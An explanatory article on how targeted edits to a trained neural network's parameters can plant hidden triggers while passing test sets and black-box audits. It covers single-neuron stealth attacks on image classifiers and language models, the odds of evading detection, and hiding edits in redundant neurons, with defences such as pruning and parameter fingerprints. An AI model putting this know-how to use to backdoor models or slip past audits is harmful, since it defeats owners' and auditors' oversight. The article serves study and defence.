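# Tampering with trained neural networks: how targeted edits to decision regions can go undetected

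## What are a network's decision regions, and what does it mean to edit them?

Tampering with a trained neural network means changing its stored numbers so that its output changes on a few chosen inputs and stays the same, or nearly the same, on the rest. Anyone who can write to the model's file can attempt it. The change needs no new training data and can be very small, and some published attacks alter only a single unit. Ordinary testing compares a model's answers with known answers on a sample of inputs, so it won't detect a change that affects only inputs outside the sample. Engineers use closely related techniques to correct mistakes in networks already in service.

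A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds a number called its bias, and applies a fixed rule to the result. Training sets the weights and biases (together, the parameters). Once training stops, the parameters and the connections between units completely determine the function.

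The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A *decision region* is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives the same answer. The regions cover every possible input without overlapping, and the boundary between two regions lies where their classes tie for the highest score. An *edit* is a deliberate change to a trained model's parameters or structure, made without ordinary retraining. An edit that changes any of a classifier's answers moves these boundaries.

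### Linear pieces and latent space

Most exact results about editing concern networks whose units apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(s, 0). A ReLU unit is on when it receives a positive number, which it passes through unchanged, and off when it receives a negative one, which it turns into zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share one on–off pattern form a *linear region*, which is a polygon in two dimensions and a polytope in more. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with pieces that meet at the boundaries between regions.

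*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows how the pieces arise in a small example. Three units in the first layer divide a plane into seven pieces with three straight lines. One unit in the second layer adds a line that bends wherever it crosses an earlier one. This line splits six of the seven pieces, bringing the total to thirteen. The maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found far fewer in practice.

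A decision region usually spans many linear regions, and a decision boundary can run through the middle of a linear region. Linear regions are also hard to write down. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) needed 4,640 inequalities to define a single linear region of a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Still, the piecewise structure is a great help to anyone who wants to edit a network, because around almost any input the network is a linear formula that can be calculated exactly from the parameters.

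It is often convenient to split a network in two. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, write it as F∘Φ, where Φ is the earlier layers, which turn an input into a list of internal numbers called its feature vector, and F is the final layers, which turn the feature vector into a score. The space of feature vectors is the *latent space*. An edit to F alone changes the scores in some area of the latent space, so it affects every input whose feature vector lands in that area, whatever the input looks like.

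### What shape the regions have

Evidence suggests that each decision region is a single connected piece, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of inputs that an ImageNet classifier (a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes) put in the same class, and searched for a path between them that never left the class. They found one for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, including pairs in which one input was random noise nudged into the class. The regions were not convex, however. A random blend of two images from one region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually fell outside.

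A region in one piece can still have holes. It is *simply connected* if any closed loop inside it can also shrink to a point without leaving the region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of one predicted class into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a mesh of further images from the same class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers. The result holds at the resolution of the test, half a grey level per pixel. On an artificial region with a known hole, the procedure missed the hole when its radius was half that resolution or less.

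Showing that a decision region is simply connected gives little evidence that a model is free of tampering. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slide around a missing ball, so a simply connected region remains simply connected after a small ball is cut out of it. Using a finer mesh would not change that.

### A patch in the plane

The effect of an edit is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the unit square. A linear classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 and labels the point red if the score is positive and blue otherwise. Its two decision regions are triangles that meet along a diagonal of the square.

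Now add one ReLU unit. Tyukin and colleagues write the added term in general as D·ReLU(⟨x, w⟩ − b), where w holds the unit's weights, ⟨x, w⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs, b is a threshold and D is a gain that scales the result. Take w = (1, 1), b = 1.9 and D = −19. The new score is

x₁ + x₂ − 1 − 19·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9).

The unit is off and the score is unchanged wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.9. Beyond that line the score falls steeply, reaching zero at x₁ + x₂ = 1.95.

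| Point | Score before | Score after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.30) | −0.50 | −0.50 | blue, unchanged |
| (0.90, 0.90) | 0.80 | 0.80 | red, unchanged |
| (0.96, 0.96) | 0.92 | 0.54 | red, unchanged |
| (0.99, 0.99) | 0.98 | −0.54 | red becomes blue |

Only a triangle at the top right corner of the square changes class. Its short sides are 0.05 long, so it covers 1/800 of the square.

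If the owner draws 1,000 test points uniformly at random and checks their labels, the probability that they all miss the triangle is (1 − 1/800)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 29%. Comparing exact scores with the old ones is a much stronger test, because the scores change on a larger triangle, 1/200 of the square, which 1,000 points miss less than 1% of the time. But whoever makes the edit can shrink the patch, though this requires a steeper unit. With a threshold of 1.99 and a gain of −199, the part that changes class is 1/80,000 of the square, and 1,000 label checks miss it nearly 99% of the time.

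Two features of the example carry over to real networks. First, a single ReLU unit acts on the entire half-plane beyond its threshold line, and the patch is small here only because the square ends at the corner. The size of the patch therefore depends as much on the range of possible inputs, or of possible feature vectors, as on the unit. Second, the edit leaves the blue region in two separate pieces. A path search like that of Fawzi and colleagues would fail to connect them, but the search has to start from a blue point in the corner, and anyone who has such a point has already found the edit.

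### Editing as repair

The same operation can also be used to fix bugs. Retraining a large network to correct one mistake takes a lot of computation, may require data that no longer exist, and can introduce new mistakes. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an editor should reliably produce the wanted answer on the chosen input, change other answers as little as possible (called locality), and require little computation. The paper's basic editor shifts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most favours the wanted label, until that label has the top score. The paper also proposes Editable Training, which prepares a network for later edits by penalising side effects during the original training.

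They tested this by making 1,000 separate edits to a classifier of small photographs with an error rate of 6.3%. With an ordinarily trained network, the best editing method shifted the error rate by an average of 1.77 percentage points per edit. Editable Training cut that to 0.86 points, or roughly 86 images in a test set of 10,000, and left the starting error rate almost unchanged. An owner who compared the model before and after an edit would notice a shift of that size. Each edit gave a test image a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so about nine in ten of the new labels were wrong. The method still worked, because it doesn't depend on the new label being correct.

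Gradual adjustment gives no guarantee about untested inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) obtained a guarantee for whole regions in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. The difficulty is that changing a weight in a ReLU network can change both the slope of the function within each linear region and the boundaries of the regions. They solve this by keeping two copies of the weights. One stays frozen and only determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the repair changes one of its layers. The linear regions then cannot move, and the output at any fixed input depends linearly on the change.

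That makes repairing a region a finite problem. Because the network is linear within each linear region, if the outputs at the corners of a polytope in that region meet a requirement of the form "this score is at least as large as that one", so do the outputs at the infinitely many points between them. Each corner contributes a few linear inequalities. A linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, then finds the smallest change to the layer that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer can.

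In one small example, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Checking the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough to test the whole range. The original network outputs −0.5, −1 and −1 at these inputs, so it fails at the last two. Changing a single weight by −0.2 moves the outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which all meet the requirement.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to a digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of clean images and about 20% of foggy ones. They required it to give the correct answer along 100 lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version. Accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by 5.9 points. They also repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space of a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, which took about 21 seconds. All 5,466 sampled points that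 had been right stayed right, and the repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other known violations.

A change to existing weights can still have effects far from the repaired region. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, avoid this by adding a small patch network, which can be placed anywhere, not only in a corner. For each side of the target polytope, a pair of ReLU units outputs 1 on the inner side and falls to 0 within a narrow margin outside. A further unit is fully on only where every pair outputs 1, and it switches on a linear correction. If the margin is narrow enough, the output stays exactly the same on every linear region that does not touch the target. On a simplified collision-avoidance network, their patches made no correct region incorrect, while in their runs the 2021 linear-programming method made up to 8% of the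 correct regions incorrect.

Fu and Li also used patches to remove a watermark, as someone who stole a model would want to do. A watermark is a set of images with odd, prearranged labels that lets an owner prove where a model came from. The patches changed the model's answers on all 100 watermark images, and test accuracy stayed at 96.8%.

Work on provable repair continues, for instance in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Some special cases have efficient solutions, but the general problem is much harder. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) places patching a network while preserving its other required properties in a complexity class well beyond that of linear programming.

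### Edits, adversarial examples and poisoned data

Editing is easily confused with two other attacks that make a network give wrong answers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to push it across a decision boundary, without changing the model. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, and ordinary training then produces a faulty model. An edit is made after training and leaves the data clean, so a search of the training data for planted examples will find nothing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, lists evasion (the use of adversarial examples), data poisoning and model poisoning separately. Model poisoning is the closest category to a malicious edit.

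One reason to distinguish edits from adversarial examples is mathematical. Wurm points out that when only the input varies, as in an adversarial example, the weights are constants and questions about a ReLU network can be expressed in linear arithmetic. When the weights vary too, each layer multiplies one unknown by another. Even in a network with no ReLUs, where the usual verification questions have efficient algorithms, letting the weights range over narrow intervals makes verification as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

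An attacker can use either editing or poisoning to plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A *trigger* is an input, or a pattern within an input, that makes the tampered model behave as the attacker chose. In the plane, any point in the corner triangle is a trigger. The owner's usual safeguard is a *test set*, a collection of inputs with known answers that were not used in training. Tyukin and colleagues assume that the owner keeps this set secret from the attacker, and they call an edit a *stealth attack* if it changes the output on the trigger but not on the test set.

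Depending on their access, outside auditors may have more than a test set to work with. In a *black-box audit*, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A *white-box audit* gives full access to the architecture and parameters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this allows far more thorough tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. If the model has been edited, that evidence covers only the inputs the auditor thought to try. In the plane, a black-box auditor would find the edit only by happening to test a point in the corner triangle. A white-box auditor would immediately see an extra unit with a gain of −19 in a formula whose other weights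 are all 1, though an edit would not stand out so easily in a network with millions of weights.

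## How can one changed neuron alter a chosen decision and still pass every test?

Suppose an edit changes a model's answers on a share p of ordinary inputs. The probability that n independent random tests all miss the edited region is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the owner runs 10,000 tests, that probability is about 90%. Even if one test lands in the region, the owner may not notice, because a classifier that is 95% accurate already gives about 500 wrong answers in 10,000 tests and the edit adds only one more.

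If a fraction p of ordinary inputs falls in the altered region, the owner needs about 3/p random tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit, because the chance that n tests all miss, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when n times p is about 3. If p is 1 in 100,000, that means 300,000 tests. If n random tests all miss, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that the region holds less than about 3/n of ordinary inputs. After 10,000 clean tests, a model that handles a million inputs a day could still be giving about 300 altered answers a day.

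Real test sets are often weaker than this calculation suggests. Owners tend to reuse the same test set, and running the same 10,000 images again adds no information. A bigger problem is that p measures how often ordinary inputs land in the region, not how large the region is. An attacker who builds a trigger image can target a part of the latent space that ordinary images never reach. Then p is practically zero, and testing with ordinary images won't find the edit, however many the owner uses.

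An attacker who hasn't seen the test set can't check that an edit preserves the network's decision on every item in it. But changing a single neuron (also called a unit) can make it very likely that all those decisions stay the same.

### An early version

In *PoTrojan*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018) started with a tiny network that converts four-digit binary numbers to decimal. They added one neuron that sums the four digits and outputs 1 only if the total is 4, which happens only for 1111. Its output has a weight of −1, so the network's result for 1111 drops from 14.922 to 13.922, which rounds to 14 instead of 15. The other fifteen results stay exactly the same.

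They then did the same to AlexNet and VGG16, two ImageNet classifiers with 8 and 16 layers. For each of five trigger images, at every layer of both networks, they calculated the sum that the image produces and added a neuron that switches on only at that sum. The trigger always switched its neuron on, and none of 1,000 other images did.

By the 3/n rule, 1,000 tests in which the neuron stays inactive show only that fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary images would activate it. The neuron also outputs 1 at a single input value and 0 everywhere else, which is unusual enough that anyone reading the architecture would notice it. A second design avoids this by using three neurons with ordinary step functions. The paper gives no way to calculate the risk of an accidental activation in advance.

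### What counts as a stealth attack

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) gave such a calculation in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and introduced the name "stealth attack". A longer paper by Tyukin and colleagues, first released in 2021 and published in 2024, strengthened the theory and added experiments.

In both papers, the owner's secret test set consists of M inputs and the untouched model's outputs for them. The owner periodically checks that the model still gives the same outputs. According to the 2020 paper, an attacker who had the test set could retrain the model to match those outputs while also learning the trigger.

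Write Fₐ for the edited version of F, the final layers. Given two numbers ε ≥ 0 and Δ > 0, the attack succeeds if

|F(Φ(u)) − Fₐ(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every u in the test set, and

|F(Φ(u′)) − Fₐ(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ for the trigger u′.

The definition requires that no output on the test set moves by more than ε and that the output on the trigger moves by at least Δ. The owner compares outputs with earlier outputs, which is a stricter check than comparing them with correct answers. Even so, an attack that uses a ReLU unit can achieve ε = 0, so every score on the test set stays exactly the same. The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the network gives, by connecting the unit to that class's score and making Δ large enough to make it the highest.

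The 2021 version by Tyukin and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows an upper limit for M. The published version drops this requirement. The attacker can build the unit without knowing M, which matters only for calculating the odds.

### The added unit

We can keep the formulas short by rescaling the latent space so that the feature vectors of all the test items lie within distance 1 of the origin. The trigger has feature vector x′. As in two dimensions, the attack adds the term D·ReLU(⟨x, w⟩ − b), with w pointing in the direction of x′. The switching plane is perpendicular to w, and the threshold b places it a fraction (1 + γ)/2 of the way from the origin to x′. The attacker chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the plane lies 95% of the way to the trigger.

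The unit is off on the origin's side of the plane. Beyond the plane, the added term has to reach Δ at x′, so the unit's steepness is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the unit ten times as steep.

The attack therefore succeeds with ε = 0 if no test item lies beyond the plane. The plane cuts a cap off the ball, much as the line in the two-dimensional example cut a corner off the square. In two dimensions, a cap is small only if the cut is close to the edge. If the trigger is a third of the way from the centre to the edge and γ is 0.9, the cap covers about 30% of the disc, and a reasonably large test set would almost certainly have items in it.

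### Why high dimension makes this easy

In a ball with 200 dimensions, the same cut removes only about two millionths of the volume, because a vector's length is usually spread across many coordinates. The squares of the coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in n dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, which is 0.07 when n = 200. The vector typically extends about as far in any direction chosen without reference to it. Nearly all the other points in the ball are therefore close to the centre when measured along the line from the origin to the trigger. The trigger is the exception because its whole length lies along that line.

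A short geometric argument gives the 2020 result. Suppose the attacker picks x′ at random from the ball, and one test item has the feature vector y. The proof counts y as a problem if ⟨x′, y⟩ is at least γ‖x′‖², where ‖x′‖ is the length of x′. The choices of x′ for which this happens form a smaller ball, with the origin and y/γ at opposite ends of a diameter. Since y is no longer than 1, the smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/(2γ), and it fills at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ of the unit ball. Each of the M test items rules out at most that share of the possible triggers, so the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

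1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

When γ is close to 1, each test item rules out up to about a quarter of the possible triggers in two dimensions, one in a million in 20 dimensions, and one in 10⁶⁰ in 200 dimensions. An owner would need about 2ⁿ test items in n dimensions to cancel the attacker's guarantee.

### The odds of success

In the later paper, the attacker doesn't pick the trigger from the whole ball but places it in a random direction at a chosen distance δ from the origin, where δ is at most 1. If the attacker can find an input with exactly the intended feature vector, the probability of success is at least

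1 − M · [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ(n/2 + 1/2))] · [1/(γδ)] · (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the ratio of the two gammas is close to √(2/n). Each test item rules out a cone of directions around itself, and the expression that multiplies M is an upper limit on the share of all directions that lie in one cone. The last factor matters most because it is a number below 1 raised to a power that grows with n, so it shrinks very quickly as dimensions are added.

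For a test set of 2,500 items, the formula gives these minimum probabilities of success:

| Dimensions n | γδ = 0.3 | γδ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | no guarantee | 0.99996 |
| 100 | no guarantee | above 0.99999 |
| 150 | 0.76 | above 0.99999 |
| 200 | 0.98 | above 0.99999 |

At n = 20 and γδ = 0.3, the formula gives a lower bound of −306 on the probability. Probabilities are never negative, so this bound is uninformative, and the attack could still succeed. Raising γδ to 0.9 restores the guarantee, because the trigger is then near the edge of the ball and only a test item in almost the same direction could lie beyond the plane.

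High dimension therefore helps the attacker but isn't essential. With n = 10 and 2,500 test items, the 2020 formula gives no guarantee, since 2¹⁰ is only 1,024. The later formula guarantees a probability above 0.9999 if γδ is 0.99, but the attacker then needs a steeper unit and a trigger whose features are about as extreme as any in the test set.

A larger test set helps the owner only when conditions are less favourable to the attacker. With 200 dimensions and γδ = 0.3, the attacker's guarantee disappears at about 126,000 test items, a realistic number. With γδ = 0.9, it lasts until about 10⁷³ items.

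### What the attacker has to know and do

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The mildest is that the attacker knows the radius R of some ball, not necessarily the smallest, that contains the feature vectors of the whole test set. The attacker can sometimes calculate R from the weights and the range of pixel values, or estimate it from a few similar images. Tyukin and colleagues used about 1% of the available images to estimate it in their experiments.

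The attacker must also be able to find inputs that produce the feature vectors the attack needs. The theorem assumes that some input comes close to any given point at distance δ from the centre. As stated, this assumption often fails, because the output of a ReLU unit is never negative and many of the features are exactly zero for any particular image. Tyukin and colleagues get around this by working only with the directions in which the features can move. The attack still needs just one unit, but the n in the formula becomes the number of those directions, which can be far smaller than the number of features.

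The most demanding requirement is precision in finding the trigger. The attacker adjusts an image step by step until its feature vector is near the intended point, but rarely reaches that point exactly. Let α be the remaining distance as a fraction of δ. With 200 dimensions, 2,500 test items, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the guaranteed probability is 0.956 if α is 0.01 and 0.105 if α is 0.05, and there is no guarantee if α is 0.10.

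The same method works for triggers that resemble a particular image, which the paper calls the target. The attacker centres the construction on the target's feature vector instead of the origin. The same bound holds, but R is now the distance from the target to the test items. An attacker with several possible targets can try them all and keep the one with the smallest α.

### Concentrational collapse

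These theorems hold for every possible test set, including the worst one for the attacker, so the risk of failure grows in proportion to M. Owners usually draw their test items at random, and Tyukin and colleagues prove that this makes the attacker's job easier. They assume that the feature vectors are spread out enough that no small ball in the latent space holds a disproportionate number of them. A constant C, set to 100 in their examples, controls how uneven the spread can be.

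Randomly drawn vectors in a high-dimensional ball crowd together when seen from almost any direction, as described above. A second thousand test items will mostly look the same to the added unit as the first thousand. In the new bound, part of the risk doesn't depend on M at all, and the part that does shrinks exponentially with n. A test set that seemed large enough under the earlier theorem may turn out to be far too small. The paper calls this *concentrational collapse*. It makes a large difference when the attacker's aim is poor:

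| Miss α | Guarantee for any test set | Guarantee for a random test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | none | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.148 |

It also allows the trigger's feature vector to differ from the target's in only a few directions. If they differ in just 5 of 200, the guaranteed probability is still 0.669 at α = 0.01 and 0.326 at α = 0.3, where the earlier theorem gives no guarantee.

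The assumption about spread is strong, though. If many features are exactly zero, the vectors lie in thin slices of the latent space, and small balls centred on those slices contain far more of the vectors than their volume would suggest. The theorem then doesn't apply with n equal to the full number of features. Its figures for 200 dimensions apply only to networks whose features vary in all 200.

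### Trials on real networks

Tyukin and colleagues tested the attack on two kinds of image classifier. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and was 87.56% accurate. They used 1,000 random images from the training data as the owner's secret test set. In each of 20 attempts, they picked a target image, darkened it to make the task harder, searched for a trigger close to it and added one ReLU unit. In 13 attempts, the unit's output was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images.

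In the other seven, at least some test images switched the unit on. The paper counts these as failures, which is strict because a small output from the unit needn't change any label. An owner who checked only the labels might have missed some of the seven too.

The network had 128 features at the point of attack, but on average only about nine were non-zero for a given image. In nine dimensions, with the attack's settings (γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5), the bound gives no guarantee even for a perfectly placed trigger, but the attack still worked about two times in three.

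The other classifiers read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The owner's test set had 2,475 images, and the attackers used between 109 and 128 active features out of 200. This time they compared adding a unit with replacing an existing one, which leaves the number of units unchanged. They then repeated the attack in a reduced latent space of 30 to 39 dimensions. Each entry is the number of successes in 20 attempts:

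| Setting | Unit added | Unit replaced |
|---|---|---|
| All active features, δ = 1/3 | 20 | 17 |
| Reduced dimensions, δ = 1/3 | 10 | 8 |
| Reduced dimensions, δ = 2/3 | 20 | 17 |

This is the pattern the theory predicts. Fewer dimensions make the attack less reliable, and moving the trigger further out makes up for it.

In the first MNIST attempt, α was 0.179, and the theorem's limit on the risk from a single test item was about 16%. That limit gives no guarantee for more than six items, yet the attack passed all 2,475. With perfect aim, the limit would have been about 0.05% per item, still too high to give a guarantee for a test set that large. The paper describes its bounds as conservative, probably because the proof has to allow for test items at the edge of the ball that each rule out different directions, while most real feature vectors lie further in and many have similar directions.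 The theorems explain why the attack gets easier or harder, but the evidence that it works on these networks comes from the trials.

Another check shows that the edit was responsible in most cases. When the attackers gave the 20 MNIST triggers to the original networks, 14 received the same label as the target digit, so they weren't adversarial examples for the unedited model. The other six already crossed a decision boundary before the edit, so part of the change in those images may not be due to the added unit.

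### Redundant neurons as hiding places

Adding a unit changes the network's architecture, which anyone can see by comparing it with the documentation. Replacing a unit avoids this, but the network loses whatever the old unit did, so the attack depends on finding a unit that does almost nothing.

Tyukin and colleagues ranked the units in a layer by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights. A unit with small outgoing weights has little influence on later layers, so they replaced the one with the smallest sum. This ranking needs only the parameters, not the test set.

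Such units were common. In the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers removed each of 128 units in turn and compared the answers on the 1,000 test images with the originals. For 85 of the units, no answer changed. For the rest, fewer than 3% of the answers changed, and usually fewer than 1%. An attacker needs only one such unit, though removing all 85 at once might change some answers, since one unit may be dispensable only because another does the same work.

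They also trained 100 digit classifiers for each of five sizes of the layer under attack, from 10 units to 400. Removing the lowest-ranked unit left every test answer unchanged in more than 90% of the networks with 400 units and more than 60% of those with 10. In the networks with 100 or 400 units, when any answers changed, fewer than 0.3% did. Removing a unit was more likely to do harm in the smallest layers, and the harm could be large.

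Large networks usually have more units than they need, which helps them learn, so most of them probably have many units that could be replaced unnoticed. As one defence, the paper recommends pruning, which means removing surplus units before releasing a model. It also recommends keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameters, which would expose a replaced unit even if it never affected a test.

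### Limits, and what later work adds

Twenty attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Thirteen successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 41% and 85%, and 20 successes with any rate above about 83%. The networks were also small, with at most 200 features at the point of attack and input images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

The appearance of the triggers limits the attack in practice. The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very much like their targets, but the MNIST triggers were noticeably different and might make a person who saw one suspicious. The experiments also treated pixel brightness as continuous, while image files normally store it as whole numbers. Rounding a trigger shifts its feature vector slightly. The unit also responds, though more weakly, to inputs close enough to the trigger, so rounding won't necessarily stop the attack, but Tyukin and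 colleagues didn't test this.

The best later evidence comes from a defensive use of the same idea. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues plant a neuron that switches on only for a secret image and so acts as a watermark. Tyukin and Gorban co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication, but the networks are much larger: the ImageNet classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16, and two systems that locate objects in photographs.

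They reversed the order of the steps, giving the neuron random weights and then optimising an image to activate it strongly, rather than finding a trigger and fitting a neuron to it. In each layer they tested, they replaced the neuron that had the smallest weights, and repeated this with 50 random neurons per layer in the classifiers and 40 in the object detectors. No ordinary image in the validation data produced as strong a response as the trigger. This is a weaker standard than the neuron staying off completely for ordinary images, and the paper reports that the change had minimal, not zero, impact on performance. The result still shows that a single neuron can pick out one image in a network of realistic size.

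Sutton and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often ordinary inputs will activate such a neuron. When there are many coordinates, the limit is roughly the feature vectors' average variance per coordinate, divided by the square of the gap between the neuron's threshold and the length of the average feature vector. The limit is lowest when the latent space has many coordinates but the features vary mainly in a few directions, because a randomly chosen direction will not capture most of the variation. In networks with a built-in lock, which work properly only when the secret pattern is present, neurons in very early layers could be unreliable because those layers had too few dimensions.

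Another of their results lets someone who already knows which neuron to examine calculate an upper limit on its rate of false alarms from data alone. If none of the sampled inputs activates the neuron, the limit depends only on the number of samples. For 10,000 samples, the formula gives about 2%. The 3/n rule gives a tighter limit of 0.03% because it applies to one threshold fixed in advance, while the formula uses an inequality that covers all thresholds at once. With either method, even an examiner who has found the neuron needs a very large sample to show that it almost never activates.

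Related single-neuron attacks have met less strict standards. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes an attack on two-layer networks in which one participant in joint training takes over a neuron and makes it respond to a backdoor pattern. The attack had a very high success rate, but test accuracy fell by up to 4%, which an owner with a record of earlier outputs would notice. *HAMLOCK* (2025) changes one neuron in the first layer and relies on malicious hardware for the rest of the attack.

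The number of coordinates in a layer can be a poor guide to how vulnerable the layer is. The CIFAR-10 network had 128 coordinates, but the attackers could use only about nine at a time. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) replaces this number with the intrinsic dimension, which measures how easily feature vectors can be separated from one another, to predict which layers of a language model are easiest to edit.

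## Can a single answer of a language model be changed in the same way?

Altering one neuron can also change a language model's reply to a chosen prompt, and in some ways this is easier than attacking an image classifier. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, it scores every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token according to the scores, and repeats. To change the reply to a prompt, an attacker has to change the scores the model computes for it.

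Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks. Each token has its own feature vector, and every block adds something to it. The attention part of a block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. The last token's vector therefore reflects the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the first token of the reply.

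### A detector and a response

Leaving out a factor that varies between models, the feed-forward part turns a feature vector x into

x + W₂σ(W₁η(x)).

Here η is a normalisation step, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and σ is a function similar to ReLU, close to zero for negative numbers. Each neuron has a row in W₁, which acts as a detector, and a column in W₂, which acts as the response. The neuron uses the row to compute a weighted sum of the normalised features. If the sum is positive, the block adds a multiple of the column to x.

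*Stealth edits to large language models* describes a method that overwrites one such pair. The new row points in the direction of the trigger prompt's feature vector. The new column is a vector, found by step-by-step optimisation, that makes the later blocks produce the wanted text. The method needs no training data, and it keeps the architecture the same by overwriting an existing neuron with very small incoming weights. The paper presents the method as a way to correct false statements and warns that an attacker could use it too.

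An attacker can't adjust text gradually like an image, because words are discrete. Instead, the attacker starts from a prompt and fits the detector to that prompt's feature vector, so there is no error in matching the prompt to the detector.

### Why normalisation helps

As in the plane, a detector isolates a small patch only if something limits how far inputs can extend beyond its threshold. In a language model, that limit comes from the normalisation layers, which designers include to keep the numbers in a stable range. Apart from a fixed stretch and shift, these layers rescale every feature vector to the same length, so the vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere.

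On a sphere of radius 1, no vector extends further in the trigger's direction than the trigger itself. A plane just inside that point cuts off a small cap centred on the trigger. If τ is the trigger's vector and φ is another prompt's vector, the detector responds when

⟨φ, τ⟩ ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is a small threshold. In the paper's experiments θ is 0.005, so the detector responds only to vectors within about 5.7 degrees of the trigger. How many ordinary prompts fall in that cap depends on how widely their vectors spread over the sphere.

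### Intrinsic dimension

The paper measures this spread by the *intrinsic dimension*. For a distribution D of feature vectors and a number δ, it is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ),

where x and y are two vectors drawn independently from D. When δ is 0, the condition holds if x extends at least as far as y does in y's own direction. The rarer this is, the easier it is to separate the vectors and the higher n is. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, n(D, 0) is exactly d, and each extra dimension halves the probability.

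For vectors on the unit sphere, ⟨x − y, y⟩ depends only on the angle between x and y. This gives a short proof of the paper's bound. If two random prompts both activate the detector, both lie in a cap with a radius of 5.7 degrees, so they are at most 11.5 degrees apart. The probability that both activate it is therefore no higher than the probability that two random prompts are that close, which is 2^(−(1 + n)) by the definition of n. Since the prompts are independent, the probability for one prompt is at most the square root:

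P(accidental activation) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2).

For a general threshold, n takes the value for δ = 2θ(θ − 2).

| Intrinsic dimension n | Limit on accidental activation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.07% |
| 50 | 2 in 100 million |

Measured values of n are much lower than the number of coordinates. GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, has feature vectors with 4,096 coordinates, but n was 13.9 in one of its middle layers, in the feature space used by GRACE, an earlier editing method. Subtracting the average feature vector first, which spreads the directions out, raised n to 16.7. The limit on accidental activation is then about 0.2%.

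Very high values of n are hard to confirm. The researchers estimated n from samples of up to 20,000 prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. A single close pair among them would give an n of about 27. Checking a value of 50 directly would take tens of millions of prompts.

The paper proves a matching result for the case where the owner tests a fixed list of prompts and the attacker picks the trigger at random, for instance from many misspelt versions of a sentence. The same bound applies to the chance that any one prompt on the list activates the detector, but n now measures the spread of the possible triggers. If n is 50, a list of 10,000 prompts has at most a 0.02% chance of containing one that activates the detector. The attacker chooses the set of possible triggers and can estimate n in advance.

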